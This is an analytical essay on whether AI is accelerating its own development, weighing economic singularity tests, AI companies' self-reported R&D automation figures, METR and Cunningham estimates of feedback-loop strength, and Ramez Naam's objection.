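*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which output can become infinite at a finite date. It replaces Nordhaus's constant productivity growth with growth that comes from data, which the economy generates as it produces more. Data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite because each speeds up the accumulation of the other.

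Nordhaus then ran six tests on American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive |
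| Productivity gains from computers that official statistics miss | Negative |

In his simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached 80%. Capital's share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near. But this straight-line projection assumes that AI will not make the share rise faster, which is the point in dispute.

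The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues this work with three of his tests and several new ones. It drops the test of capital relative to output because an AI-driven economy might produce more from each unit of capital, which would lower the ratio instead of raising it. In July 2026, the lab rated six of the 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and it saw no decisive evidence overall.

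Capital's share of income was one of the two strong indicators, but that rating does not mean AI has changed the share's trend. The tracker compares recent values with the 2010 level, so a share that has kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Haver Analytics found no AI-driven fall in labour's share of American business income up to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for certain taxes, including customs duties.

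Productivity figures are just as hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, saw a productivity take-off in the 2025 data after the government cut its estimate of new jobs from 584,000 to 181,000. Another economist, Torsten Slok, saw no sign of AI in the same statistics. The lab's tracker later showed no break in productivity growth. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that output per hour also rises without any new technology when companies cut surplus hours after a downturn.

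These tests could miss a feedback loop that exists only inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. Software is easy to test automatically, so AI could become very good at improving algorithms before it is much use in a hospital or on a building site. Economic growth would then look normal while AI research accelerated.

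### What the AI companies report

Evidence from inside AI companies is more direct, but the companies report most of it themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that existing tests are insufficient and adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

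All the figures in the table are the companies' own.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code written by Claude | – | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic: lines of code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as many, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic: research decisions on which Claude beat people | 50%, models released in 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Anthropic: research work that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
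| OpenAI: share of research computing used to run coding AI | level six months earlier | 100 times as large, July 2026 |
| OpenAI: daily AI spending of the median researcher | near zero, February 2026 | about $600, late August 2026 |

The figure for work that Claude leads comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard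 method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

The share of the work that Claude leads does not measure the speed of research. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check its work. Lines of code are an even weaker guide to speed, since AI may write more code than a person would to do the same job.

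OpenAI's figures measure use rather than results. A share that grew 100-fold in six months must have started at 1% or less, so the increase is large partly because coding AI used so little computing power before. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that spending per researcher climbed steeply from late July. He guesses that employees gained access then to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Higher spending suggests that researchers find the systems useful, but it doesn't show how much faster they make discoveries.

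Workers estimate larger speedups from AI than the independent evidence supports. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experienced programmers were slower with AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, warns that such surveys are hard to calibrate. It also criticises the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that research accelerates substantially before AI automates all of it.

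METR has also tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record with budgets of up to $10,000 and made only small contributions. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would produce about a 4% gain.

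*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI doing research to a robot that picks apples from the lower branches. The robot quickly collects everything within reach, then adds little until someone builds a taller one. A burst of discoveries after a new model arrives is therefore poor evidence of a lasting increase in speed.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

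Cunningham and colleagues combined these kinds of evidence into an estimate of the loop's strength. They ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It would if the following product is above 1:

r × (rise in research effort per point of ability) × (points of ability per unit of software efficiency)

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index. They estimate the last term from Epoch's data on past systems, in which the index rises by about 6.5 points when computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better software has the same effect as more computation. If r is 1, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

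The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI had little proven effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, the gain was about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they expect it to be getting stronger as AI becomes more useful.

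This calculation uses the index score of Opus 4.8, but the staff who reported the fourfold gain were using Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview scores higher on the index, the gain per point was smaller than 9%. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, would be about 4% per point.

The conclusion is much more sensitive to r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, while research input triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. A gain of 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out extended, rapid acceleration.

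Spending offers a second way to estimate the middle term. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the share they spend on running AI researchers indicates how much those researchers contribute. Older studies imply that one more point on the index helps research about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the same AI. For that to raise total research effort by 15%, AI researchers would have to make up at least half of all research spending. No company publishes this share, but it was probably far below half in early 2026, given how little computing power OpenAI was using to run AI for coding.

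A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. With r at 1 and a gain of 9% per point, the product is nearly 0.6. Each 1% improvement in software from outside the loop then leads to almost 0.6% more, which leads to about another 0.3%, and so on. The total is more than double the original improvement, but it does not grow without limit. Progress could therefore be much faster with AI's help and still slow down if staff and computing power stopped growing.

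More capable AI also brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this feedback loop already operates at AI companies. The size of the world economy and local opposition can both limit this loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

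In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computation would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. Jack Clark of Anthropic later gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because full automation does not guarantee acceleration. If r were 0.5, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

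Companies may also choose to limit this feedback loop. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it would slow or stop development if the risk became unacceptable.

### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam argues that if AI were speeding up its own development, progress should have accelerated, and that it has not. Epoch's index supports his argument. It has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, even though AI went from occasionally helping with research to leading a quarter of it at one company during that time.

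AI may be contributing even if the growth rate is steady, because research also gets harder. Suppose r is 1 and software efficiency triples every year. Research input then has to triple every year to maintain that pace. If a company's staff and experiments only double, AI has to make them 1.5 times as productive to keep growth from slowing. If staff and experiments triple, the growth rate is the same without any contribution from AI.

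*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a number modelled on an epidemic's reproduction number. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1.

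This reply defends the claim that AI helps with research better than the claim that an explosion has begun. In a self-sustaining loop, growth would speed up even with fixed staff and computing power, and both have been increasing. A loop far above the threshold should therefore have produced a clear acceleration by now, unless new training runs are still delaying its effects. A loop just above the threshold would be harder to detect. If the product were 1.1, the growth rate would rise by only about 12% while software efficiency tripled. That is smaller than the gap between Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year and OpenAI's of 16.4.

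METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025, which also makes Naam's premise uncertain. But AI-led research cannot explain the start of this acceleration, because Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. AI that assisted people might explain some of the acceleration, as might more computing power or better training methods.

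Researchers could separate these causes only if companies published how fast their research staff, experimental computing, AI use and software efficiency were growing. If efficiency kept tripling while staff and computing grew more slowly than before, AI would be the most likely explanation. If efficiency grew only as fast as staff and computing, Naam's doubts would be much harder to answer.
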